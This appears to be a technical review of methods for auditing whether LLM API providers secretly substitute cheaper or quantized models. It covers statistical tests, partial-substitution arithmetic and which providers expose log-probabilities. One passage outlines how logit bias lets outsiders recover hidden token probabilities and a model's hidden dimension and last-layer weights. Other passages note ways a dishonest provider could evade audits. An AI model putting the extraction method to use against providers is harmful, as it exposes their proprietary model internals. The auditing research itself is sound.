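Repeated checks need a stricter rule than a single test. With a 5% false-alarm rate, hourly checks would produce more than 400 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changed. Chauvin and colleagues therefore reported a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four days.

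Eight endpoints met this condition, but only one of the changes has been directly confirmed. According to Together AI's public changelog, the company began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model twice the size, on January 29, 2026. Two other flags involved DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected that model to a newer version a few days before the Mistral change, and the researchers suggest that Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud may have done the same, but nobody has confirmed this. The causes of the other five changes are unknown.

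### What can go wrong at a tie

B3IT depends on the API applying the temperature the auditor requests. If a provider ignored the setting and sampled at $T = 1$, the two-token example would again need 17,300 queries instead of 45. The auditor would probably notice during the search, because at $T = 1$ a large share of prompts give varying answers. A provider that raised the temperature only slightly would be harder to detect. *API-TAIL* does not assume that an endpoint honours its sampling settings, but its test needs the model's weights.

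As the temperature falls towards zero, the number of requests needed to find a border input approaches a limit, but at exactly zero many providers depart from that limit. Chauvin calls this a mystery and doubts that special handling of $T = 0$ fully explains it. One possible cause is how servers break exact ties. When rounding gives two tokens identical logits, a server that samples at a tiny positive temperature picks each half the time, but one that takes the maximum may always pick the token that comes first in the vocabulary. The prompt would then be a border input at temperatures just above zero but not at zero.

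A tie also magnifies the effect of harmless changes on the output. In the two-token example at $T = 0$, a new load pattern or chip that moved the gap between the logits by 0.02 would raise the share of "A" from 50% to 69%. Spreading the samples over the day reduces false alarms from changing load, as it does for logprobs, but it doesn't reduce those from a permanent move to different hardware.

Like MET, B3IT repeats its prompts, which makes the audit recognisable. A dishonest provider can't list the border inputs in advance, because they are specific to each endpoint and the auditor doesn't publish them, but it can look for the same five odd tokens arriving every day. Rewording a border input would probably destroy the tie, whereas the auditor can reword questions such as "Name a random colour". Bruckner argues that this makes such questions hard to filter, since the fingerprint lies in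 the distribution of answers rather than in particular words.

A cache could make B3IT report a change even at an honest provider. If a gateway stored one answer to each short prompt and returned it every time, all five ties would seem to disappear at once.

### Why border inputs don't identify a model

Chauvin and colleagues checked whether border inputs found on one endpoint were also border inputs on another. When both endpoints served the same model, a border input on one had 2.4 times an ordinary prompt's odds of being a border input on the other. When the endpoints served different models, it had 1.07 times the odds, which is close to no relationship.

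The figure of 2.4 is low for verifying identity. Only a small share of prompts are border inputs, so most of those found on one endpoint probably won't be border inputs on another, even when both serve the same model. Some of these providers may have used different quantization, which would also remove ties. But an auditor who searched for ties on a local copy and expected to see them at an honest provider would raise many false alarms. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, the search found dozens of border inputs on Anthropic's own API in fewer than 5,000 requests, but none on Amazon Bedrock in about 15,000.

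B3IT might still work as an identity test for a reseller that claims to forward requests to the developer's API. The auditor could find border inputs on the developer's API, then send them to both that API and the reseller during the same hours. Chauvin and colleagues did not test this use.

After a real change, the old border inputs may no longer produce ties, and the auditor may have to search again. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a fixed set of prompts for every endpoint. Its system, Stability Monitor, makes 800 requests per check, each for a few tokens. It converts the replies into vectors and compares the old and new sets by their energy distance, a measure closely related to the MMD. It then adds up the evidence over successive checks, accounting for repeated testing.

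In controlled trials, Stability Monitor detected a swap of a 16-bit Qwen2.5-14B for an 8-bit copy at the first check after the change. It reacted just as quickly when only the serving software changed, from vLLM to Transformers, so a flag doesn't show which change occurred. A drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks to detect. Leshin and colleagues report only about one example of each kind of change and no false-alarm rate. In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged a harmless change on a live endpoint at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed.

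### Cheap text tests for different models

Text-only tests don't need near-ties when the substitute is a distinct model, because its output probabilities differ enough from the original's to show up at ordinary temperatures. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called distributional fingerprint auditing (DFA), in which a model chooses from short lists of letters, numbers or colours. DFA uses five such questions and 250 requests in total. It compares the answers to each question with stored answers from the official API, giving one p-value per question.

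DFA combines these with the Cauchy combination test. With equal weights for $J$ questions, the combined p-value is

$$p = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\tan\left(\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-p_j\right)\pi\right)\right)$$

A very small p-value dominates the sum. If the five p-values are 0.001, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the combined value is about 0.005, so one revealing question is enough even if the other four show nothing.

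Miao and colleagues report high detection rates across all 240 ordered pairs of 16 models, including swaps within a model family. They calculated the cost of an audit for four of the models, and it ranged from $0.003 to $0.048. Text-only tests already cost so little for this task that using log-probabilities would save an auditor almost no money.

The number of queries an audit needs still depends on how similar the two models are. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* estimates it with a small pilot before the audit begins. The method, IRIS, asks for random digits or strings and measures how well one to four replies separate the claimed model from each suspected substitute. It then fits a straight line:

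$$\ln\left(1-\text{AUC}(m)\right) \approx a - I\,m$$

where $m$ is the number of replies and $I$ is the rate at which the error falls. If $a$ is −0.7 and $I$ is 0.5, an error of 1% takes eight queries. If the substitute is more similar and $I$ is only 0.25, it takes 16. The actual method uses cautious bounds for both values, because extrapolating from four replies tends to be optimistic.

On six Qwen3 models, budgets set this way reached the target error for 87% of pairs, compared with 73% when the same total number of queries was split according to a fixed rule. The error falls as the number of independent queries grows, and one long reply cannot replace many short ones. The budget is valid only for substitutes that the auditor included in the pilot, so an unexpected substitute could take many more queries to detect.

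### Costs compared

The table counts the new API requests for one check, assuming the auditor has already collected the reference answers. For B3IT, it leaves out the 250 reference samples and the initial search, which took fewer than 1,500 requests on most live endpoints. For RUT, it leaves out 10,000 local replies.

| Method | Needs from the API | Requests per check | Output tokens per check | Claimed model's weights | Smallest change detected in its tests |
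|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs | 10 | 10 | Not needed | One fine-tuning step |
| B3IT | Text at low temperature | 15 | 15 | Not needed | One fine-tuning step, slightly below the 0.9 threshold |
| MET | Text | 250 | About 10,000 | Not needed | Half of the weights set to zero |
| MMLU algebra questions | Text | 1,000 | About 5,000 | Not needed | One weight in 16 set to zero |
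| Stability Monitor | Text | 800 | A few per request | Not needed | 8-bit copy of a 14B model |
| RUT | Text | 100 | Up to 3,000 | Needed | 4-bit copy, with moderate power |
| DFA | Text | 250 | One short choice per request | Not needed | Different model from the same family |

The last column can't be used to rank the methods, because the tests used different models, changes and definitions of success. The entries for MET and the algebra questions come from the pruning tests in the original TinyChange benchmark. MET detected 4-bit copies well in other experiments, but nobody has measured the effects of 4-bit rounding and of setting half of a model's weights to zero on the same scale. The two methods with the fewest requests are change tests, and neither has a published error rate for comparing a provider with an independent copy of the claimed model.

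## What if honest settings vary, or only some requests are substituted?

Most of the power figures so far depend on the auditor knowing which settings an honest provider uses and on a dishonest provider sending every request to the substitute. Neither assumption is safe with a commercial API. Dropping either one lowers a test's power, and dropping both can leave the test with no power, however many queries the auditor sends.

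### One threshold for many honest settings

Two hosts can run identical weights but sample from them differently. Each host sets a temperature and chooses whether to cut off unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling allows only the k most probable tokens at each step, and top-p sampling allows only the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. A host can also discourage repetition with a presence penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of every token already in the text. At temperature 1, a penalty of 1.5 divides the odds of repeating a token by about 4.5. A repetition penalty scales the logit instead. Hosts may also add a default system prompt or store the weights with fewer bits, usually without documenting these choices.

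MET and RUT can flag an honest provider if the auditor guesses its decoding settings wrong. A composite null avoids this by accepting any setting on a list. Gao and colleagues accepted two precisions in their audit of Llama endpoints, while *API-TAIL* accepts 16 to 19 settings that differ in temperature, truncation, penalties, system prompt and precision.

To calibrate such a test, the auditor runs the claimed model locally under each setting, simulates many honest audits, and finds the value that the test statistic exceeds in only 5% of them. The auditor uses the highest of these values as the threshold. The false-alarm rate is then at most 5% for every setting tested, but it has no guaranteed limit for settings the auditor left out.

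The higher threshold reduces the test's power. Suppose a test scores each reply, and the claimed model's scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at the reference settings. The average over 200 honest replies exceeds 0.116 only 5% of the time. If another legitimate temperature raises the average score by 0.2, the threshold has to rise to 0.316 to keep that 5% rate. The test would detect a substitute that raises the average by 0.3 in more than 99% of audits with the first threshold, but in only 41% with the second.

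### The arithmetic of dilution

Now suppose that the provider sends a fraction $r$ of requests to the substitute and the rest to the claimed model. Any average over the replies moves by only $r$ times as much as it would under full substitution. If $\delta$ is the full shift and $\sigma$ the noise per query, the number of queries needed is

$$n(r) = \left(3.29\,\frac{\sigma}{r\,\delta}\right)^2 = \frac{n(1)}{r^2}$$

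A test that needs 100 queries to detect full substitution therefore needs 10,000 at $r = 0.1$ and a million at $r = 0.01$.

The same rule applies to MET. The MMD between the reference and such a mixture is $r^2$ times the MMD between the reference and the substitute. At 10% substitution, the MMD for the replies about the sea would fall from 1.625 to about 0.016. Random fluctuations in the MMD are inversely proportional to the number of replies, so the auditor again needs 100 times as many.

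Cai and colleagues tested MET on such mixtures by replacing 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of stored outputs from Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B with outputs from an 8-bit copy. For each share, they simulated 100 audits with MET's usual Wikipedia prompts. When 20% of the outputs came from the copy, power fell to about 5%, the rate at which the test flags an honest provider.

The paper uses $p$ in two ways. In its description of the attack, $p$ is the probability that a request goes to the genuine model, but in the experiment, it is the share of replies from the 8-bit copy. The result at $p = 0.2$ therefore shows that a provider can substitute on 20% of requests unnoticed, not 80%. The experiment shows this only for 8-bit copies and one sample size. By the rule above, detecting 20% substitution takes 25 times as many replies as detecting full substitution.

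Data on distinct models also fit the rule. Fang and colleagues developed KBF, a test based on obscure numerical facts. They mixed stored replies to find the smallest share of substituted requests that KBF flags in 95% of audits. With one round of queries, the share was 34% when Kimi-K2 stood in for Claude Opus and 75% when GLM-5 stood in for Claude Sonnet. A second round lowered these shares to 23% and 55%. If the second round doubles the number of queries, the rule predicts 24% and 53%. For two other pairs, the share fell from 35% to 22% and from 42% to 34%, where the rule predicts 25% and 30%.

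Substituting fewer requests also saves the provider less. If the substitute costs a fifth as much to run, replacing 10% of requests cuts the provider's computing bill by 8%, and replacing half cuts it by 40%. A large provider might still find an 8% saving worthwhile.

A provider also doesn't have to choose requests at random. Zhu and colleagues allow the probability of substitution to depend on the prompt and on earlier requests. If a provider substitutes only on programming questions, an audit that asks only travel questions has an $r$ of zero. Some partial substitution is legitimate. Wu and colleagues point out that a customer may have accepted a fallback model that answers when the first choice is unavailable.

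### Why extreme replies survive dilution better than averages

Detection is harder when honest settings vary and only some requests are substituted than when either happens alone. In the first example, if a substitute raises the average score by 1 when it answers every request, it raises the average by only 0.1 when it answers 10% of them. That is less than the 0.2 that a legitimate temperature setting can cause. More queries can't help, because the threshold never falls below 0.2 however small the noise becomes.

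Counting replies with extreme scores can still detect substitution. Suppose 80% of the substitute's replies score like honest ones and 20% score 5. If 10% of requests are substituted, about 20 of 200 replies come from the substitute, and about four of those score 5. If honest scores follow a standard normal distribution, only about one honest reply in 740 scores above 3.

| | Average of 200 scores | Number of scores above 3 |
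|---|---|---|
| Flag if, with one honest setting | above 0.116 | at least 2 |
| Power at 10% substitution | 42% | 93% |
| Flag if, with a legitimate shift of 0.2 | above 0.316 | at least 3 |
| Power at 10% substitution | under 1% | 80% |

Averaging mixes the four extreme replies with 196 ordinary ones, while counting extreme replies keeps them separate. A shift of 0.2 in every score also makes few ordinary replies extreme, so the count's threshold barely has to rise. This advantage depends on the substitute sometimes writing text to which the claimed model assigns very low probability. If the substitute only shifted every score slightly, as an 8-bit copy might, counting would do worse than averaging.

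### How API-TAIL works

*API-TAIL* turns this idea into a test for open-weight models. The auditor sends 200 different prompts once each and scores every reply on a local copy of the claimed model. The score starts from the surprisal of each token, which is its logprob with the sign reversed. Write $s_t(T)$ for the surprisal of the token at position $t$ when the local copy uses temperature $T$, $H_t(T)$ for the average surprisal of a token drawn from the local copy at that position, and $\sigma_t^2(T)$ for its variance. The standardized excess surprisal of a reply of $L$ tokens is

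$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{L}\left(s_t(T) - H_t(T)\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sigma_t^2(T)}}$$

In the Australian capital example, the surprisals at $T = 1$ are 0.408 for "Canberra", 1.408 for "Sydney" and 2.408 for "Melbourne". Their probability-weighted mean is 0.832, and their standard deviation is 0.651. A one-word reply therefore scores −0.65, 0.88 or 2.42. The score measures how surprising a reply is compared with what the claimed model would normally write at the same positions, so an open-ended prompt doesn't automatically produce high scores.

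One very unlikely token can make a longer reply's score extreme. If a reply has 30 positions with the same spread as this one, the denominator is 3.57. A token with a probability of 6 in a million has a surprisal of 12 and adds 11.2 to the numerator. If the rest of the reply is average, the whole reply's score is 3.1.

The auditor next fits a single temperature to the whole batch by computing all 200 scores at every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeping the one that brings their sum closest to zero. Suppose the provider samples at 0.5 and so answers "Canberra" 87% of the time. Its replies look too predictable when scored at $T = 1$, with an average of −0.42, but average zero when scored at $T = 0.5$. The fit can also correct for part of the effect of truncation, penalties and system prompts, which likewise make a whole batch more or less predictable. Because the fit forces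 the average to about zero, the average is no longer evidence of substitution, and the test relies on the extreme scores instead.

Finally, the auditor counts the replies with a score above 3 at the fitted temperature and flags the endpoint if the count exceeds the composite threshold. In the paper's four main test conditions, the thresholds were 7, 5, 8 and 5 out of 200. If the scores were normally distributed, an average of only 0.27 replies out of 200 would score above 3. The thresholds are much higher, probably because some penalties and system prompts make replies surprising in ways that no temperature can reproduce.

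### False alarms on real endpoints

The paper tests two claimed models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, which many hosts sell through OpenRouter. It tests each model in two conditions, short answers (at most 30 tokens, with temperature fixed at 0.5) and long answers (up to 400 tokens, with the host's default sampling). Across 26 endpoints that the paper classes as plain and honest, the highest false-alarm rates in the four conditions were 0.035, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.069. All are under the paper's limit of 0.10, but 0.069 is above the calibration target of 0.05.

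The classification relied on the hosts' metadata, their documentation, and a short check that they obeyed the temperature setting. Nobody inspected the weights. If one of these hosts secretly substituted another model on a few requests, its low flag rate would be a missed detection instead of a correct pass.

The list of honest settings also has to include the ones hosts use. Without the five penalty settings, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of short-answer audits. When the list included them, the rate was at most 3.5% for every Qwen endpoint. The researchers included penalties because an earlier study of theirs had found that the developer's endpoint applies a presence penalty of about 1.5. An auditor who didn't know this might have accused the developer of substituting another model for its own.

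One host used settings outside the list, and the test flagged it in 79% of short-answer audits and 99% of long-answer audits. The host serves Qwen in FP8 and documents that it adds its own system prompt, so the paper left it out of the 26. The list did include a default system prompt, but evidently not one similar enough to the host's.

Eight endpoints that served 4-bit weights passed almost every short-answer audit, with flag rates of at most 1.3%. On long answers, the three Qwen endpoints passed every time, while the five Gemma endpoints had flag rates from 2% to 53%. Four of those five also ignored the temperature setting, so the flags can't be attributed to precision alone. The list of honest settings includes copies with 4-bit integer weights, so the threshold partly allows for such rounding, and a customer who regards undisclosed 4-bit weights as cheating needs a different test.

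### Power against partial substitution

To measure power, the researchers mixed real API replies from substitute models with replies they generated locally from the claimed model. The table gives the power at 10% substitution with 200 requests.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, third-party host | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |
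| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Power is at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings. All three exceptions involve Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model. On long answers, power to detect it is 0.69 when a third-party host serves it but zero when the developer does. Doubling the requests to 400 and raising the substitution rate to 25% increases power in the developer-served case only to 0.07.

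The paper doesn't explain this gap, but different default settings could. On short answers, where the temperature is fixed, the test has similar power on the two deployments. On long answers, each host uses its own defaults, and the developer's defaults may keep the old release from writing text to which the new one assigns low probability. If so, a dishonest provider could evade the test by sampling conservatively from a closely related model.

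Counting extremes also doesn't escape the $1/r^2$ rule in these data. Under that rule, a test at 5% substitution needs four times as many requests as at 10% to reach the same power. If cost grew only as $1/r$, twice as many would do. The short-answer results favour the first:

| Substitute | 10%, 100 requests | 5%, 200 requests | 5%, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, third-party host | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
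| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.51 |

This is probably because a composite null allows for several extreme replies in each batch, so the few extra ones from the substitute have to stand out from the random variation in that number. The method starts with a much stronger signal than an average would, but halving the substitution rate still roughly quadruples the number of requests needed.

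### Did the older tests really fail?

*API-TAIL* also reports results for RUT and MET with the same list of honest settings and the same threshold rule. Both had zero power against 10% substitution on short answers, for Qwen and for Gemma. These comparisons come from a company preprint by the developers of the competing method, who used adapted versions of both tests. MET, for example, had two API replies per prompt instead of the usual ten. In a separate check on Qwen with ten replies per prompt and a temperature of 1, MET still had zero power at substitution rates up to 25%, even when the substitute was DeepSeek.

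The result is plausible because neither test corrects for an unknown temperature. When the researchers removed the temperature fit from their own method and scored every reply at $T = 1$, its power also fell to zero in three of the four conditions. So the two tests may have failed more because they lack this correction than because of any weakness in ranks or the MMD. An auditor could estimate the provider's temperature and generate RUT's local replies at that temperature, but the paper doesn't test this. When the provider's settings are known, RUT detects partial substitution, as Zhu's team showed for 4-bit copies.

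The method of fitting the temperature also matters. Maximum likelihood, the standard method, gives more weight to replies with a large variance. Weighting all replies equally raised power by 0.22 on short Qwen answers, 0.63 on long ones and 0.09 on short Gemma answers. The two methods chose almost the same temperatures, but equal weighting produced fewer extreme values under unusual honest settings, so the threshold could be lower (5 instead of 10 on long Qwen answers).

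Another experiment restricted the scores to the 20 most probable tokens at each position, the most that many APIs return. Short-answer results didn't change, but power on long Qwen answers fell from 0.69 to 0.08. The tokens that reveal a substitute often rank far below the claimed model's top 20. An auditor with the weights can compute every token's probability, but one who relied on a trusted host's top-20 lists would lose most of the evidence.

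### Planning an audit for a given share

IRIS, the random-string method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, also tests replies one at a time, but without using the claimed model's weights. It trains a classifier on labelled replies from the claimed model and possible substitutes. A reply counts as a "tell" if the classifier classifies it as untypical of the claimed model.

The paper shows when partial substitution is cheap to detect. Let $q$ be the probability that a substitute's reply is a tell. If honest replies almost never are, the auditor can flag the endpoint after a single tell, and the number of queries needed for a miss probability of $\beta$ is

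$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{r\,q}$$

With $q = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.05$, this gives 100 queries at 10% substitution and 1,000 at 1%, so the number of queries grows as $1/r$ instead of $1/r^2$. But to keep false alarms at 5% over 100 queries, at most one honest reply in 2,000 may be a tell. Confirming such a low rate takes about 6,000 reference replies with no tells, so the auditor sends fewer queries to the suspect API but more to the trusted one.

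The paper's main experiment uses a more practical rule that compares the share of tells with the share measured on honest replies, so the number of queries needed again grows as $1/r^2$. Every audit used 80 queries, on mixtures of replies from 17 commercial and open models.

| Share of requests substituted | Average power |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.30 |
| 20% | 0.67 |
| 30% | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.96 |

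These averages exclude 54 of the 272 model pairs because the two models' replies were too similar for the method. The false-alarm rate averaged 1.7%, but it exceeded 5% for about 8% of the remaining pairs and reached 56% for one. A stricter rule lowered that maximum to 39% but also reduced the power at 30% substitution from 0.85 to 0.78.

IRIS also calculates query budgets for partial substitution. The budget for detecting 30% substitution with 90% power and 5% false alarms averaged 112 queries, but only 18% of the pairs reached that power. The paper attributes the shortfall to small calibration samples of about 33 replies. An auditor should therefore treat the calculated budget as a minimum.

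The share of tells also gives an estimate of $r$. Suppose 5% of honest replies and 65% of the substitute's replies are tells. If 20 of 80 audited replies (25%) are tells, the estimate is (0.25 − 0.05)/(0.65 − 0.05), or 33%. If the auditor doesn't know the substitute, its rate of tells could be anything up to 100%, so the data support only a lower bound of (0.25 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05), or 21%.

All these calculations assume that the provider decides independently for each request whether to substitute. A provider that switches models under heavy load will substitute on long runs of requests. In a simulation at 30% substitution, power fell from 1.00 with independent requests to 0.77 when the provider switched in blocks of about 16. Eighty requests then contain only about five independent blocks, and most of those may come from the genuine model. Spreading the requests over several days would help.

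Honest variation is a problem for IRIS too, although ordinary temperature changes have little effect on random strings. A small temperature change triggered a flag in 8% of audits, a large one in 30%, and a change in reasoning effort in 61%. The paper also compared hosts of the same open-weight model and found that 14 of 15 pairs gave distinguishable replies, including hosts that both advertised FP8. It counts these as real differences in quantization or GPU software, and they may be, but an auditor who used one host as the reference would flag most of the others even if none of them had changed the model. IRIS calibrates its threshold on a single reference deployment, so it controls false alarms only for hosts that serve the model the same way.

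### Could log-probabilities settle each reply?

If an API returned genuine logprobs for every token, an auditor might be able to judge each reply separately, which would largely remove the problem of dilution. No published study seems to have tried this. The auditor would run each returned text through a local copy of the expected model and compare the two logprobs at every token, which gives 30 comparisons for a 30-token reply. The logprobs for a genuine reply would differ only because of numerical noise and differences in software, while those for a substitute's reply would also differ because the two models disagree.

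The earlier two-token example assumed a logprob shift of 0.025 and noise of 0.02. Suppose that every token in a substitute's reply shows such a shift in a known direction, and that the noise is independent from token to token. About 14 tokens per reply would then be enough to detect 95% of substituted replies, with a 5% false-alarm rate over a whole audit of 30 replies. At 10% substitution, those 30 replies would contain at least one detectable substitute about 95% of the time. Averaging one-token logprobs over requests would take about 700 queries for the same task, and the text test from that example would take about 1.7 million. These assumptions are optimistic, since real shifts vary in size and direction, but distinct models would usually differ by far more than 0.025.

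Varying settings should also matter less. If the server computes logprobs before it applies the temperature and penalties, those settings don't affect the comparison. A hidden system prompt would still change the logprobs, but it would change them in every reply. If the provider used a different model for only some requests, the replies would fall into two groups, one close to the local copy and one further away, and the auditor could see this split without knowing the provider's exact settings.

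An 8-bit copy is hard to detect. If rounding the weights changes the logprobs by no more than a different inference engine does, the logprobs of honest and substituted replies overlap, and no single reply is conclusive. The auditor would then have to average over many replies again, and the number needed would grow as $1/r^2$.

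## How many APIs return log-probabilities, and in what condition?

An auditor can compare logprobs only if the API returns them, and in 2025 most did not. Chauvin and colleagues sent the prompt "x" to all 813 endpoints on OpenRouter and got an answer from 710. They repeated the request with logprobs switched on, and 164 of the 710, or 23%, returned logprobs. Many of the 103 endpoints that didn't answer failed because of rate limits, so the share among all 813 could be from 20% to 33%. The 164 included every xAI model then available, several OpenAI models, and open-weight models such as Qwen, Gemma and Llama.

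Cai and colleagues had made a smaller count in March 2025 from the documentation of 11 providers. Five offered the top 5 or top 20 logprobs. Together.ai and Cohere returned only the logprob of the sampled token. Anthropic, Mistral, Amazon Bedrock and Nebius returned none.

Documentation is not always reliable, though. Nebius counts as a provider without logprobs in that table, but Chauvin's team tracked 36 of its endpoints using logprobs later the same year. Either Nebius added the feature in between or its documentation was incomplete. An auditor can check whether any endpoint returns logprobs with one cheap request.

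### Access to the newest closed models

OpenAI still offers logprobs, but not for its strongest models. As of October 2026, its API reference, *Create chat completion*, allows customers to request up to 20 per token, but notes that the list may be shorter and that support varies by model. As of November 2026, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove the logprob options from a request unless they set the reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers, to "none". That setting is available for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so an auditor can't get logprobs from the last two.

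The rule is older than GPT-6. A September 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* lists the same restriction on that model's logprobs, and requests for logprobs from the original GPT-5 and its smaller versions cause an error. Even a supported model may return incomplete logprob data. One user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reports that the GPT-5.4 series returned the sampled token's logprob but left the list of alternatives empty.

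Customers also can't set the temperature while reasoning is on. An auditor of GPT-6 Astra therefore loses not only the logprob tests but also B3IT, the text-only test that relies on near-ties at low temperature. The auditor can still use ordinary text at the default settings, which was enough for KBF's audit of Astra with obscure numerical facts.

For a model such as GPT-6.1 Terra, an auditor can turn off reasoning to get logprobs, but the audit then covers only requests without reasoning. A reseller could send those requests to the genuine model and cheat on the others, for example by reducing the reasoning that customers paid for.

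Google has gone further than OpenAI and excluded a whole generation of models from logprob support. In July 2025, Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* introduced an option on the Vertex AI platform to return logprobs for up to 20 alternatives per token, and Google's Vertex AI reference still listed the logprob fields in March 2026. By August 2026, however, neither Vertex AI nor Google AI Studio returned logprobs for the two newest models, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still did, as J_Kvt reported on Google's developer forum in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. A reply confirmed that this was intended for all Gemini 3 models but gave no reason.

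Access to Gemini's logprobs had been unreliable before that. In *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, one developer describes almost a year in which logprobs worked only on Vertex AI, then also on the standard Gemini API, and then on neither. Another, in *Get logprobs at output token level*, hit a daily limit after three requests. A monitoring project that depends on one provider's logprobs can therefore lose access to them at any time.

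Reasoning also makes logprobs less useful when an API returns them. The server samples new reasoning for each request, and the probabilities of the answer's tokens depend on that reasoning. The logprob of the answer's first token would therefore vary because of sampling as well as rounding, which removes much of its advantage over text. A one-token request can avoid this if the API shows the reasoning, because no sampled text comes before the first reasoning token.

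### Provider by provider

The table gives the latest evidence for each provider. Most entries date from 2025, so some providers may have changed their policies since. A dash means that neither 2025 count lists that provider's reasoning models separately.

| Provider | Logprobs per token | Reasoning models | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 20 | Only with reasoning off; never for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI, October and November 2026 |
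| Google | None for Gemini 3; still available for 2.5 Flash | Excluded with the rest of Gemini 3 | J_Kvt, August 2026 |
| Anthropic | None | None | Cai and colleagues, March 2025 |
| Mistral | None | None | Cai and colleagues, March 2025 |
| xAI | 8 | Included (Grok 4) | Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 |
| DeepSeek | 20 | – | Cai and colleagues, March 2025 |
| Amazon Bedrock | None | None | Cai and colleagues, March 2025 |
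| Azure | 5 | – | Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 |
| Together.ai | Sampled token only | – | Cai and colleagues, March 2025 |
| Hugging Face | 5 | – | Cai and colleagues, March 2025 |
| Fireworks | 5 | – | Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 |
| Nebius, Chutes, Hyperbolic | 20 | – | Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 |
| Crusoe | 20 | Included (DeepSeek R1) | Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 |

A provider can also keep returning logprobs but change which requests it accepts. For example, GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter must allow at least 16 output tokens, while those sent directly to OpenAI have no such minimum. Chauvin and colleagues found that the restriction began between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on September 24, 2025, when requests started to return errors saying that "max_output_tokens" had to be at least 16.

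Chauvin's team lists this as a way a provider can obstruct an audit, but it may have been an accident. OpenAI uses the name "max_completion_tokens" in its older Chat Completions API and "max_output_tokens" in its newer Responses API, and OpenRouter may simply have moved its traffic from the older API to the newer one. The added cost was small in any case, since hourly requests with 16 output tokens would cost about $1.70 a year instead of $0.14.

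### What logprobs reveal about a model

Providers have a reason unrelated to audits for restricting logprobs. In 2024, research teams led by Nicholas Carlini and Matthew Finlayson each showed that outsiders could use logprobs to extract secret information about a model. The attack relies on logit bias, an option that lets a customer add a number to a chosen token's logit before the server samples.

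Suppose an API returns only the top two logprobs for "The capital of Australia is". The list contains "Canberra" and "Sydney", while "Melbourne", with a probability of 0.090, stays hidden. If the customer adds a bias of 2 to "Melbourne", its probability rises to 0.422 and it enters the list. As long as the API reports logprobs after adding the bias, the customer can recover the original probability $p$ from the reported probability $q$ and the bias $b$:

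$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{-b}\,\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Here the odds $q/(1-q)$ are 0.731. Multiplying by $e^{-2}$ gives odds of 0.099, which correspond to the original probability of 0.090. Repeating this for every token in the vocabulary recovers the whole distribution, even though the API returns at most two values at a time.

Whole distributions in turn reveal part of the model. A model computes its logits by multiplying the weights of its last layer by a list of internal numbers, whose length is called the hidden dimension. A model might have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens but a hidden dimension of only 4,096, so every possible set of 100,000 logits is a combination of the same 4,096 patterns. An outsider who collects somewhat more than 4,096 sets can count how many are independent, which gives the hidden dimension, and can also work out the last layer's weights up to an unknown change of coordinates.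 Logprobs can also help an outsider reconstruct a hidden prompt, according to Chauvin and colleagues.

According to Cai and colleagues, several major providers removed or restricted logit bias after these attacks. OpenAI still listed it alongside the logprob options in October 2026. A provider can offer both more safely by computing the reported logprobs before adding the bias, so that the bias can't move a token into the list.

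The restrictions also prevent auditors from using a possible identity test. Cai and colleagues point out that an auditor with full logprobs could check the hidden dimension or the patterns behind the logits. Different sizes of a model usually have different hidden dimensions, so checking the dimension would expose an 8B model sold as a 70B one. A quantized copy has the same hidden dimension as the original, so this check alone would not expose it.

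The attacks don't fully explain why reasoning models return no logprobs. OpenAI's rule for these models also restricts temperature and top-p, which return no numbers to the customer, so the rule probably isn't meant only to protect the last layer.

### Truncated, rounded and noisy values

An API may return logprobs that differ from the ones the model computed, even if the provider doesn't intend to deceive. Most commonly, the API truncates the list to the k most likely tokens. If it returns only the top two tokens for the Australian capital, with probabilities 0.665 and 0.245, the auditor can infer that all other tokens share the remaining 0.090, but not how they share it. A substitute model that differed only in how it divided that 0.090 would produce the same list.

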